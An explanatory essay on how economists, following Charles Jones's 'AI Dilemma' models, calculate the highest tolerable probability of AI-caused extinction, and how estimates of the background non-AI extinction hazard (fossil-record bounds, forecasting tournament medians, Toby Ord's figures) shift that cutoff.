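# How much AI extinction risk is tolerable, and how the answer depends on the risk of extinction from other causes

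## How economists calculate a tolerable AI extinction risk

Advanced artificial intelligence may greatly speed up economic growth and lengthen lives, but it may also cause human extinction. Some economists have tried to calculate the highest probability of extinction that a society should accept in return for these benefits. Whether a given probability is acceptable can depend on how likely extinction would be without AI.

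A 5% chance of extinction from AI is much harder to justify if humanity would otherwise last for millions of years than if a nuclear war, an asteroid or something else would probably cause extinction within a few centuries. The yearly probability of extinction from causes other than AI is called the background hazard (h), and published estimates of it differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

The calculation usually starts from *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) by Charles I. Jones, a Stanford economist who models long-run growth. He built two small models of the choice, and he warns that they cannot give an exact answer because nobody can measure several of the inputs precisely. The models are useful for showing which inputs the answer depends on.

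### What a year of life is worth

Jones imagines a social planner who makes whichever decision gives society the highest expected welfare. Welfare is the sum of everyone's utility in every year, including that of people not yet born. Utility here measures how good a year of someone's life is, and it depends only on how much that person consumes.

Extra consumption does less for the rich than for the poor, and the curvature of utility (γ) sets how much less. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, to a quarter if γ is 2, and to an eighth if γ is 3. Economists call the case of γ = 1 logarithmic or log utility. Each doubling of consumption then adds the same amount of utility, so utility can rise without limit. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and the additions shrink so fast that their total is finite. Utility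 then has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can pass. In symbols, with c for consumption:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ) if γ is above 1, and u(c) = ū + ln c if γ = 1

The constant ū allows the formula to rank some lives above death. Jones sets the utility of being dead to zero. This choice is arbitrary, since a utility scale has no natural zero, but it means that a life worth living must have positive utility. When γ is above 1, the consumption term is always negative, so without a positive constant the planner would rank every life below death. The constant is also the upper limit on utility, because the consumption term approaches zero as consumption grows without limit.

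Because death has a utility of zero, the planner counts only the utility that people would have enjoyed as lost in an extinction, with no extra penalty for the end of the species. A 10% chance that everyone dies is therefore as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones concedes that these feel very different to many people, and that a planner who felt the same way might tolerate less risk from AI.

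Jones chooses the value of ū using evidence on what Americans pay to avoid danger. A typical estimate of the value of a 40-year-old's life is about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. This multiple is the value of a life-year (v), which Jones sets at 6 for the United States today.

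If we measure consumption so that today's American average equals 1, today's yearly utility is 6 for any γ. The formula then puts the ceiling at 7 if γ is 2 and 6.5 if γ is 3. With γ = 2, even infinite wealth would make a year of life only one-sixth better than an average American year is now, so a planner who believes this would see little benefit in greater wealth compared with the loss from extinction.

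Two doubts about this method affect every result based on it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the same family of utility functions but point out that this assumes the number describing how one person trades consumption today against consumption later also describes humanity's willingness to gamble with its existence. They call this "uncharted territory". The second doubt is whether the ceiling on utility is fixed. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a plain-language guide to Jones's work, Houlden (2024) relays an argument from the economist Philip Trammell that the ceiling may rise over time. A person with unlimited money a thousand years ago could not buy antibiotics, and future inventions may likewise make possible a better life than any sum can buy now. If successful AI raised the ceiling sooner, Jones's figures for γ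 above 1 would understate the risk worth taking.

### Running AI for a chosen number of years

In Jones's simpler model, the planner decides how long to run a powerful AI. While it runs, consumption grows by 10% a year, and each year carries a 1% risk of extinction. Both the growth and the risk stop when the planner switches it off. Jones treats all the growth and risk as arriving at the moment of decision. If humanity survives, people then live at the new level of consumption for ever.

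The yearly risk is a hazard rate, meaning the probability that an event happens in a given period if it has not happened already. Adding monthly hazard rates slightly overstates the chance of a catastrophe over a year, because a catastrophe can happen only once. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a study of rules for slowing AI development, gives the formula for converting summed hazard rates into a probability. At a hazard of 1% a month, the rates sum to 0.12 over twelve months, so the chance of a catastrophe during the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11% rather than 12%.

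The planner weighs one more year of AI at a time. The cost is a 1% chance of losing everything, which in consumption terms is 1% of v for each person and each future year. The benefit is 10% more consumption for the same people over the same years. It pays to continue as long as the benefit is larger, so the planner stops when

v = growth rate / yearly extinction risk = 10% / 1% = 10

Today v is only 6, so the planner switches the AI on. As people grow richer, v rises, because a year of life brings more enjoyment while an extra dollar adds less. How quickly v rises from 6 to 10 depends on the curvature of the utility function.

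With log utility, v rises slowly, with the logarithm of consumption. It reaches 10 only when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% growth a year. Over 40 years, a 1% annual hazard gives a probability of extinction of 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. A planner with log utility therefore accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction for a two-in-three chance of a 55-fold rise in living standards. For comparison, Jones notes that American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

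With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. The planner runs the AI for 4.5 years and accepts a 4% extinction risk. With γ = 3, the planner runs it for 2.4 years and accepts a risk of about 2%.

These results depend heavily on the assumed yearly risk. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the stopping value of v falls from 10 to 5. Americans' v is already above 5, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the curvature. For a planner with log utility, doubling the risk reduces the time the AI runs from 40 years to zero. Jones describes the 1% and 2% figures as "completely made up".

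Poorer people would accept more risk. With γ = 2, someone living on half the American average has a v of 2.5, well below 5, and would want the AI switched on even at a 2% yearly risk. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a Stanford interview republished by the university's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones said that AI entrepreneurs who are unusually tolerant of risk may take gambles that the average person would refuse.

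Population size and the planner's discount rate do not affect the stopping point, because each multiplies the loss and the benefit equally. The notes from Markus' Academy (2023), the Princeton webinar series where Jones presented an early version, summarise the rule as using AI until the value of the lives lost at the margin exceeds the gain in growth.

The model also leaves out all growth without AI. This overstates the case for taking the risk, because ordinary growth will eventually make people rich anyway. Houlden reworked the model so that the economy grows by 2% a year whenever the AI is off and the risk builds up over time. For a planner with nearly logarithmic utility (γ = 1.01), the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the accepted probability of extinction from about 31% to 14%. With γ of 2 or 3, the planner no longer uses the AI at all.

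### Adopting AI now or never

Jones's richer model includes ordinary growth from the start. The planner chooses once between adopting AI permanently and never using it. Adoption carries a one-time, immediate probability δ that everyone dies. If humanity survives, consumption grows faster forever. In later talks, including *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), he calls this "the Oppenheimer Question", after the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. The model gives the highest acceptable value of δ without requiring an estimate of the actual risk, so anyone can compare that limit with their own estimate.

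Suppose that society's welfare is U(without AI) if the planner declines and U(with AI) if the planner adopts and humanity survives. Extinction has a welfare of zero. Adoption therefore has an expected welfare of

(1 − δ) × U(with AI) + δ × 0

and the planner adopts when this is greater than U(without AI). The two options are exactly equal at the cutoff (δ*), the highest one-time probability of extinction at which AI is still worthwhile. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

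δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

If success would make the future twice as good in total, the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%. If success would make it 5% better, the cutoff is a little under 5%.

The last step is to calculate the two welfare totals. Timing matters because ordinary growth needs decades to do what AI might do quickly. Jones's planner gives later years less weight for one reason, time preference, which means valuing welfare less only because it comes later. Population growth has the opposite effect, since a later year with more people contains more welfare. The effective discount rate (r) is time preference minus population growth. Population growth is the birth rate minus the death rate, so a higher death rate raises r. Jones sets time preference minus the birth rate at 1% and the death rate at 1% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100 years. This makes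 r 2%, so the welfare of a year 35 years away counts about half as much as the same welfare today.

Now let consumption start at 1 and grow at a yearly rate g. With γ above 1, each year's utility is the ceiling ū minus a shortfall. The shortfall begins at 1/(γ − 1) and shrinks at the rate (γ − 1)g as people get richer. Discounting every year at r and adding them all up, for each person alive today, gives

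U = ū / r − 1 / [(γ − 1) × (r + (γ − 1)g)]

The first term is the welfare of a society that stays at the ceiling forever. The second is the welfare lost because society has not yet reached the ceiling. Faster growth can reduce only the second term.

The simplest application is the singularity case, the limiting assumption that successful AI makes consumption infinite at once. The shortfall disappears and welfare is ū / r. With γ = 2, r = 2% and 2% growth without AI, the arithmetic is short:

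- With AI: 7 / 0.02 = 350.
- Without AI: 350 − 1 / (0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325.
- Cutoff: 1 − 325 / 350 = 7.1%.

So a planner with these values should refuse infinite wealth for everyone if the price is an 8% chance of extinction. The reason is easier to see when the cutoff is split into two factors, as Jones does:

δ* = 1 / [1 + (γ − 1)v] × 1 / [1 + (γ − 1)g / r]

where g is now growth without AI. The first factor is 1/7. It is the gap between today's utility and the ceiling, as a share of the ceiling, and it would be the whole answer (14.3%) if the economy without AI stood still for ever. The second factor is 1/2. With growth at 2% and discounting at 2%, ordinary progress closes half of the gap without any gamble.

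Jones's cutoffs for an AI that leaves mortality unchanged are as follows. He uses γ = 1.01 in place of log utility (γ = 1) because the formula is undefined at exactly 1.

| Curvature (γ) | Utility ceiling (today = 6) | Cutoff if AI brings 10% growth | Cutoff if AI brings a singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 106 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 7 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The curvature of utility, γ, affects the cutoff far more than the power of the technology does. Raising γ from 1.01 to 3 lowers the cutoff for 10% growth by a factor of about 18. With γ at 2, moving from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the cutoff by barely two percentage points. Jones said in a Stanford interview that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity". That is roughly true when utility has a low ceiling, because 10% growth alone closes two-thirds of the gap to that ceiling.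 But it is badly wrong near log utility, where moving from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the cutoff from 35% to 93%.

At exactly γ = 1, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for a singularity. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. His preference for higher values is reasonable, but it depends partly on which conclusions he finds believable. Someone who finds it absurd to accept a 93% risk has a reason to reject γ = 1.01, and someone who thinks a 2.6% limit is too cautious when the reward is unlimited abundance could likewise object to γ = 3. When Jones assumes that AI also lengthens lives, the cutoffs are much higher, even when γ is high.

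The discount rate matters here, although it did not when all the growth arrived at once. A planner who discounts heavily cares mostly about the next few decades, when a world with AI would be much richer than one without it. Lighter discounting gives more weight to distant centuries, when ordinary growth would have brought people close to the ceiling anyway. AI would add little in those centuries, but extinction would forfeit them all. When Jones lowers r from 2% to 0.55%, the singularity cutoff for γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. As r approaches zero, so does the cutoff, because extinction would forfeit an endless future that counts in full, while AI offers only a finite improvement.

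Jones revised this model before publishing it in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). The version that Houlden summarised in April 2024 has two discount rates instead of the working paper's one. People discount their own later years at a private rate, and the planner discounts future generations at a social rate, which can be close to zero. The cutoffs also appear to have fallen. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the slides for a follow-up project, summarises the published article with a 33% risk for log utility and a cutoff of "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3. The working paper has 4.9% for γ = 2. A lower discount rate for future generations would reduce the cutoff, and an r of 0.5% in the 2023 formula gives 2.2%. The published figure is the better guide to Jones's considered view of how much risk to take, but the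 older formula is easier to analyse because a single rate determines how much weight the planner gives to the future.

### The hazard that the model omits

In Jones's model, individuals die at a rate of 1% a year, but only AI can cause human extinction. If the planner rejects AI, humanity survives forever and consumption grows at 2% a year. This assumption is common in the field. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) observe in *Existential Risk and Growth* that a growing literature weighs the benefits of technology against its dangers in settings where halting technological development is perfectly safe.

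Individual mortality can't substitute for the missing extinction risk, because births in the model replace the people who die, whereas extinction ends births too. In a later paper on extinction risk as a source of impatience, Growiec and Prettner (2025) separate the two risks and find that a society can insure itself partly or fully against individual deaths by having children, but not against extinction. They call extinction risk an indispensable part of the discount rate.

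Jones also assigns the missing risk to the discount factor, the number that weighs next year's welfare against this year's. His 2025 slides list nuclear war and asteroid impacts as competing risks that belong there. Houlden explains in a note that if humanity has a 99% chance of surviving until next year, one unit of welfare next year is worth 0.99 units today, just as it would be for a planner who discounted the future by 1%.

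In the model where the planner chooses how long to run the AI, adding a background hazard would not change the answer if AI did not affect that hazard. Like any other discounting, it would reduce the expected loss and gain from another year in equal proportion. The now-or-never cutoff depends on r, so the size of the background hazard can change the verdict in that case.

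## Estimates of the non-AI hazard, from the fossil record to one in six per century

Researchers state extinction risk over different periods. Studies of the fossil record usually give an annual rate, the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of one in six covers a century, and forecasters in tournaments estimate the risk by a fixed date such as 2100. Jones's formula requires an annual rate because its discount rate is also annual.

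By the formula that converts summed hazard rates into a probability, a constant yearly hazard h gives a probability of extinction per century of P = 1 − e^(−100h). Solving for h gives

h = −ln(1 − P) / 100

For a risk of one in six over a century, −ln(5/6) is 0.182, so h is 0.18% a year. Dividing one in six by 100 gives 0.17%, which is slightly too low, but the two methods agree almost exactly when probabilities are small. A forecast for 2100 made at the end of 2022 covers 78 years, so the divisor is 78 instead of 100. The formula assumes the risk is spread evenly over the period, but a new weapon may be most dangerous in its first decades.

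### Natural causes

Nobody can directly observe the natural risk of human extinction. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bounds it using how long *Homo sapiens* has already survived. That time reflects every natural danger, known or unknown, whereas adding up the probabilities of known dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, would leave out any that nobody has discovered yet.

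If natural causes wipe out humanity at a constant rate μ per year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans existed about 200,000 years ago. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long is e^(−20), or about two in a billion. At a rate of 1 in a million, it is 82%. Our survival therefore makes the higher rate very hard to believe.

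The likelihood of an extinction rate is the probability that humanity would have survived its 200,000 years if that rate were correct. The upper bound depends on how small the likelihood must be before we reject a rate. With a threshold of one in ten, the bound is ln(10) / 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year (0.11% per century). With a threshold of one in a million, it is about 1 in 14,000 a year (0.7% per century), and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues regard the true natural rate as almost certain to be lower than that. They also repeat the calculation for the whole genus *Homo*, which is about 2 million years old. Because that is ten times as long, the bound at the one-in-ten threshold is ten times lower, about 1 in 870,000 a year (0.01% per century).

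These are ceilings, and survival alone cannot show how far below them the true rate is. A rate of zero would fit the record best. Fossil estimates for mammals run up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and the median hominin species lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years, depending on how researchers correct for gaps in the fossils. Both imply a hazard of very roughly one in a million a year. That is far below the 1 in 14,000 ceiling but close to the tightest one, 1 in 870,000, which the highest mammal estimate slightly exceeds. The tightest ceiling is therefore also a reasonable guess at the natural hazard. Humans may face a lower hazard than a typical mammal because they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. But the 1 in 870,000 figure comes from the survival of a genus, and *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, which belonged to it, both died out, so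 the hazard for a single species may be higher.

The record of known natural catastrophes is also consistent with the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 a year. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once in 6 million years, and the lava floods associated with mass extinctions happen once in 20 to 30 million years. Some volcanologists think that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, which would exceed that ceiling if each one killed everybody. But humans survived the largest eruption of the past 2 million years, about 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

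Survivorship bias could make the past look safer than it was. Nobody can study fossils unless their ancestors survived long enough to invent science, so any species of scientists might find a long history behind it, however dangerous its past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of scientific observation. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science typically takes a million years to appear. Nearly every such species dies out before it develops science. The few that succeed must have done so unusually fast, so they look back on a history of about 1,000 years, and a 200,000-year record would still be very surprising. If science depends on a single chance step, the bias weakens the 1 in 87,000 bound to about 1 in 53,000 at most and barely changes the 1 in 14,000 bound.

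The objection does succeed if science needs a nearly fixed amount of time to develop, such as 195,000 years, that no species could shorten. Every scientist would then find at least that much history behind their species, however great the danger, so its length would carry no information about the risk. The three researchers reject this assumption as far too confident. They note that artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. If some groups could be that far ahead of others, science could plausibly have started much earlier too.

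The bounds cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, so 200,000 years without a nuclear war provide almost no evidence about the risk they pose. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the hazard that year was, by his estimate, at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the loosest upper bound from the fossil record. Modern conditions can also make natural dangers worse. A small asteroid impact could be mistaken for a nuclear attack and provoke retaliation, and air travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local.

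### What forecasters expect

For human-made risks, researchers have to rely mostly on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute collected such judgements in an unusually systematic way in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in short-range political and economic forecasting. They made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The institute counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction.

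The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median domain expert gave 6%, according to the institute's summary in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Both totals include AI. In an article written with the institute, Rose Hadshar reports medians for AI alone of 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. If we treat the risks as independent, dividing the chance of surviving everything by the chance of surviving AI gives the chance of surviving everything else:

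- Superforecasters: 0.99 / 0.9962 leaves a non-AI risk of 0.62% by 2100. That is 0.008% a year, or 0.8% per century.
- Domain experts: 0.94 / 0.97 leaves 3.1% by 2100. That is 0.04% a year, or 4% per century.

These remainders are rough because they combine medians from separate questions, and in the experts' case from different panels, and such medians don't have to add up. In Hadshar's table, superforecasters' medians for the individual non-AI causes were 0.074% for nuclear weapons, 0.01% for engineered pathogens, 0.0018% for natural pathogens and 0.0043% for other natural causes. These sum to only 0.09% by 2100, or about 0.0012% a year, roughly a seventh of the remainder. Part of the gap may be risk that the forecasters assigned to causes not on the list. Their figures for natural causes total about 1 in 1.3 million a year, which is just below the tightest ceiling and so consistent with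 the fossil record.

Most of the disagreement about nuclear weapons concerns what would happen after a war. Superforecasters put the chance that these weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4%, while nuclear experts put it at 8%. Their estimates for extinction differed by a factor of more than seven (0.074% against 0.55%). The Forecasting Research Institute traces much of this to nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Some forecasters doubted that it would happen even after a global war, while others expected it after a small one. Those sceptical of extinction also noted that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and that some people live on remote islands or in the Arctic. Even the bleakest recent modelling falls well short of extinction. One estimate is that a war between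 Russia and the United States would kill over 5 billion people and leave some 3 billion alive.

The two groups were much further apart on biology. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction from pathogens by 2100 was 0.012% among superforecasters and 1.01% among biological experts, about 80 times higher. Only seven of those experts answered the final survey. The institute also kept this question out of the team discussions for fear of spreading dangerous ideas, so nobody had to defend an answer. Williams warns that the biological experts do not represent their field, since the institute recruited partly from people who already worked on existential risk.

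It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades. The institute therefore rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, and those who did this best also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. That might show better judgement, but superforecasters are a small community who talk to each other a lot, and their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the tournament did not materially change either group's views.

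People also estimate very small probabilities badly. Ten of 161 participants put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the answers about a million-fold. Superforecasters are more used to probabilities and would presumably be more consistent, but whether they answer 0.01% or 0.001% may still depend partly on how the question is asked.

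Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. In 2021 its users estimated a 0.17% chance that a biological catastrophe would kill more than 95% of humanity by 2100, or about 0.002% a year. Williams quotes the 0.17% figure for comparison. The forecast is old, though, and it is not a forecast of extinction, because a 95% loss would leave about 400 million survivors.

### Ord's one in six

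The highest widely quoted figure comes from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord assessed the risks one by one and estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. The largest risk was AI that does not share human values, at 1 in 10. Ord put engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers at 1 in 30 each, and a group of other human-made risks, including permanent dystopias and weapons built by nanotechnology, at 1 in 50. The estimates for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage were 1 in 1,000 each. Natural pandemics were at 1 in 10,000, as were all other natural risks combined.

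Ord's one-in-six estimate includes a 1 in 10 risk from AI, about 60% of the total. Using one in six as the background hazard therefore counts AI twice, once in the risk of building it and again in the risk of not building it. Subtracting 1 in 10 from one in six leaves 6.7%, while treating AI as independent of the other risks leaves 7.4%. The non-AI risk is therefore about 7% per century, or 0.075% a year. Combining Ord's separate non-AI estimates as independent risks gives a slightly higher figure, 8.7%, because Ord rounded each estimate.

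The same correction matters when comparing Ord with the tournament:

| | Superforecasters, by 2100 | Domain experts, by 2100 | Ord, next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% | 3.3% |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 16.7% |
| All causes except AI | 0.62% | 3.1% | about 7% |

When AI risk is excluded, Ord's estimate is only about twice that of the domain experts, and his estimate for nuclear weapons is lower than theirs.

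AI risk is harder to separate from other risks in practice than in the table. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord notes that language models could help people with little training engineer a pandemic. In Jones's calculation, that part of the pandemic risk would count as AI risk, because a society that declined AI would avoid it.

A second correction is that Ord was estimating the risk of existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. It means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or an inescapable dystopia. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses the same broad definition. News coverage often confuses the two terms. For example, *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), an article on the science site Phys.org, has "human extinction" in its headline and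 "existential catastrophe" in its opening paragraph.

The difference matters in Jones's model because the lives of people who survived a collapse would count, whether good or bad. Ord's hazard for extinction alone must be below 7% per century, but how far below is unknown because Ord did not divide the estimates that way. In the 2024 talk, Ord said that there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction, so a good share of the 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war may represent other outcomes. The 1 in 50 also includes dystopias, which humanity would survive.

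Ord did not publish new numbers in the talk but judged that climate risk had fallen, because the worst emissions path now looks unlikely and scientists have narrowed the range of warming they expect from a given amount of carbon. In Ord's view, nuclear risk had risen with the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. The picture for pandemics was mixed. But the original figures were rounded, mostly to the nearest factor of ten, and Ord said "none of them have moved that far".

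The 7% is uncertain because about 96% of the itemised non-AI risk comes from engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and the miscellaneous group, none of which has a track record. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reviewed the evidence for each cause and found that extinction from natural threats is extremely unlikely, but that it is unclear how plausibly nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could cause extinction. He notes that the philosopher David Thorstad considers Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics too high. Piers Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who later worked with Ord on the fossil bounds, did not rule out extinction from an engineered pathogen but called it extremely unlikely, which is hard to reconcile with Ord's estimate of 1 in 30.

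There is some evidence, however, for making a large allowance for dangers that nobody has yet thought of. In 2024, four years after *The Precipice* and two years after the tournament, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research on mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in all known life. They feared that such bacteria could evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that technologies not yet invented plausibly pose the greatest direct risk of extinction, but he does not estimate it.

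### Hazard levels for the calculation

A non-AI hazard of one in six is worth testing, even though it is not Ord's estimate. Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, and three times his non-AI figure of 7% is 21%. He also assumed that humanity would make serious efforts to reduce the danger, and thought the total risk would be about twice as high if it did not.

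A 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gives almost the same figure once AI is removed. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the experts on global catastrophes who were surveyed put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 19%, and the chance of extinction from AI at 5%. Removing AI in the same way as before leaves 14.7% over 92 years, which is 0.17% a year, or 16% per century. The survey was informal and is now very old, so it would be a poor best estimate, but it shows that some specialists have held a view close to one in six even with AI excluded. If a higher non-AI hazard always pushes the verdict on AI in the same direction, and the verdict stays the same even at this level, then the dispute over the lower estimates can't change it either.

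The hazard estimates in the table below span a factor of about 1,600. The natural hazard, at the low end, is fairly well established. Human-caused risks add to it, and the estimates of those are mostly informed guesses. The third column gives the average time to extinction if the hazard never changed.

| Yearly hazard (h) | Probability per century | Average time to extinction | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
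| 0.000115% (1 in 870,000) | 0.01% | 870,000 years | Fossil ceiling from the genus *Homo*, natural causes only |
| 0.00115% (1 in 87,000) | 0.11% | 87,000 years | Fossil ceiling from *Homo sapiens*; also close to the sum of superforecasters' listed non-AI causes |
| 0.007% (1 in 14,000) | 0.7% | 14,000 years | Near-certain fossil ceiling, natural causes only |
| 0.008% | 0.8% | 12,500 years | Superforecasters' total without AI |
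| 0.04% | 4% | 2,500 years | Domain experts' total without AI |
| 0.075% | 7% | 1,300 years | Ord's total without AI, existential catastrophe |
| 0.18% | 17% | 550 years | One in six, upper test value |

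## When successful AI leaves the hazard unchanged

A society that turns down AI still faces nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and asteroids. The simplest way to include these dangers in Jones's calculation is to assume that successful AI does not change them. The hazard multiplier (φ), which is the background hazard after successful AI divided by the hazard without it, is then 1. A planner who adopts AI takes the one-time risk δ, and afterwards humanity faces the same yearly hazard h as it would have without AI.

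### A hazard works like extra discounting

If h is constant, the probability that humanity still exists after t years is e^(−ht). An extinct humanity has a utility of zero, so the expected welfare of year t is the welfare of a surviving society multiplied by e^(−ht). The planner already multiplies that year's welfare by e^(−rt) because of discounting. The two factors combine into

e^(−rt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(r+h)t)

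The background hazard therefore has the same effect as raising the discount rate by the same amount. A planner who discounts at 2% and believes the background hazard is 0.18% a year makes the same choices as one who discounts at 2.18% and thinks humanity is safe from everything but AI.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, derive the same rule by starting from individuals. People who care only about themselves discount the future at the sum of their own yearly risk of death and the yearly risk of human extinction, because either would end their consumption. For a society that also values its descendants, has a constant population and has no other reason to discount, the rate is the extinction hazard alone.

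Population growth, by contrast, lowers the tolerable risk, because a larger future population has more welfare to lose. With no time preference and a population growing at 1% a year, r is −1%, and even a hazard of one in six per century is too small to make r + h positive. Total welfare is then infinite with or without AI, and the cutoff formula gives no answer. No population can grow at 1% a year forever, so the example mainly shows that the formula shouldn't be used when r + h is negative.

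When r is zero, the hazard also limits how much future there is to lose. Adding up e^(−ht) over all future years gives 1/h, the average time to extinction. That average is 870,000 years at the lowest fossil-record hazard and 550 years at a hazard of one in six per century. At one in six per century, humanity has an even chance of dying out within 380 years and about a one in six chance of lasting 1,000 years. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts humanity's expected lifespan under natural risks alone at a few hundred thousand years or more, and suggests that nuclear and biological weapons shorten it by a factor of perhaps 10 to 100.

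The background hazard makes little difference to a planner who discounts at 2%. For that planner, an endless future with no background hazard is worth as much as 50 undiscounted years at the same level of welfare. A hazard of one in six per century reduces this to 46 years.

### Why the hazard cancels in Jones's simpler model

In the model where the planner chooses how long to run the AI, the discount rate cancels out of Jones's stopping rule, so a background hazard cancels too. With γ = 2 and a 1% yearly risk from AI, the planner accepts a 4% risk of extinction whether humanity can otherwise expect to last 870,000 years or 550 years.

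A planner with much less to lose takes no more risk, because the gain shrinks in proportion to the loss. They shrink together because both start immediately and stay the same size every year.

This symmetry does not hold in the now-or-never model. With ordinary growth, a singularity would add little in distant centuries, but extinction would still lose everything those centuries would have held. A hazard that makes those centuries less likely therefore reduces the expected loss from extinction by a larger proportion than the expected gain from a singularity. If the economy without AI never grew, the hazard would cancel here too, and the singularity cutoff for γ = 2 would be 14.3% at any hazard.

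### The cutoff at each hazard level

Replacing r with r + h in the singularity cutoff gives

δ* = 1 / [1 + (γ − 1)v] × (r + h) / [r + h + (γ − 1)g₀]

where g₀ is growth without AI. The table applies this formula with γ = 2, v = 6 and g₀ = 2%.

| Background hazard per century | r = 2% | r = 0.5% | r = 0.1% | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.14% | 2.86% | 0.68% | 0 (limit) |
| 0.01% (fossil ceiling, genus *Homo*) | 7.14% | 2.86% | 0.68% | 0.0008% |
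| 0.11% (fossil ceiling, *Homo sapiens*) | 7.14% | 2.86% | 0.69% | 0.008% |
| 0.8% (superforecasters) | 7.16% | 2.89% | 0.73% | 0.06% |
| 4% (domain experts) | 7.21% | 3.04% | 0.93% | 0.28% |
| 7% (Ord, without AI) | 7.27% | 3.19% | 1.15% | 0.52% |
| 17% (one in six) | 7.45% | 3.63% | 1.77% | 1.19% |

Estimates of the background hazard differ by a factor of about 1,600, but at Jones's discount rate of 2%, this moves the cutoff for adopting AI only from 7.1% to 7.5%. At every hazard in the table, a planner adopts AI if they think it has a 5% chance of causing extinction and refuses if they think the chance is 10%. The cutoff would reach 10% only if the hazard were about 2.7% a year, which would make extinction within a century 93% likely even without AI.

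At a discount rate of zero, the cutoff rises from 8 in a million to 1.2%, almost in proportion to the hazard. How much the hazard matters therefore depends on its size relative to the discount rate, r. A hazard of one in six per century is 0.18% a year, less than a tenth of a 2% discount rate but nearly twice a rate of 0.1%.

The very low numbers in the last column are easier to understand in years of life. With γ = 2, a year at the ceiling is worth 7 units of utility, and people today are 1 unit below it. Ordinary growth shrinks that shortfall by 2% a year, so over all future years it adds up to 50 units for each person alive today. A singularity would remove the whole shortfall, which is worth about seven years of life at the ceiling. If humanity can expect another 870,000 years, the risk is worth taking only if it is below about 7 in 870,000, or 8 in a million. If humanity can expect 550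 years, the benefit falls to 6.5 years, because extinction may come before people have enjoyed all of it, and the limit on the risk is 6.5 in 550, or 1.2%.

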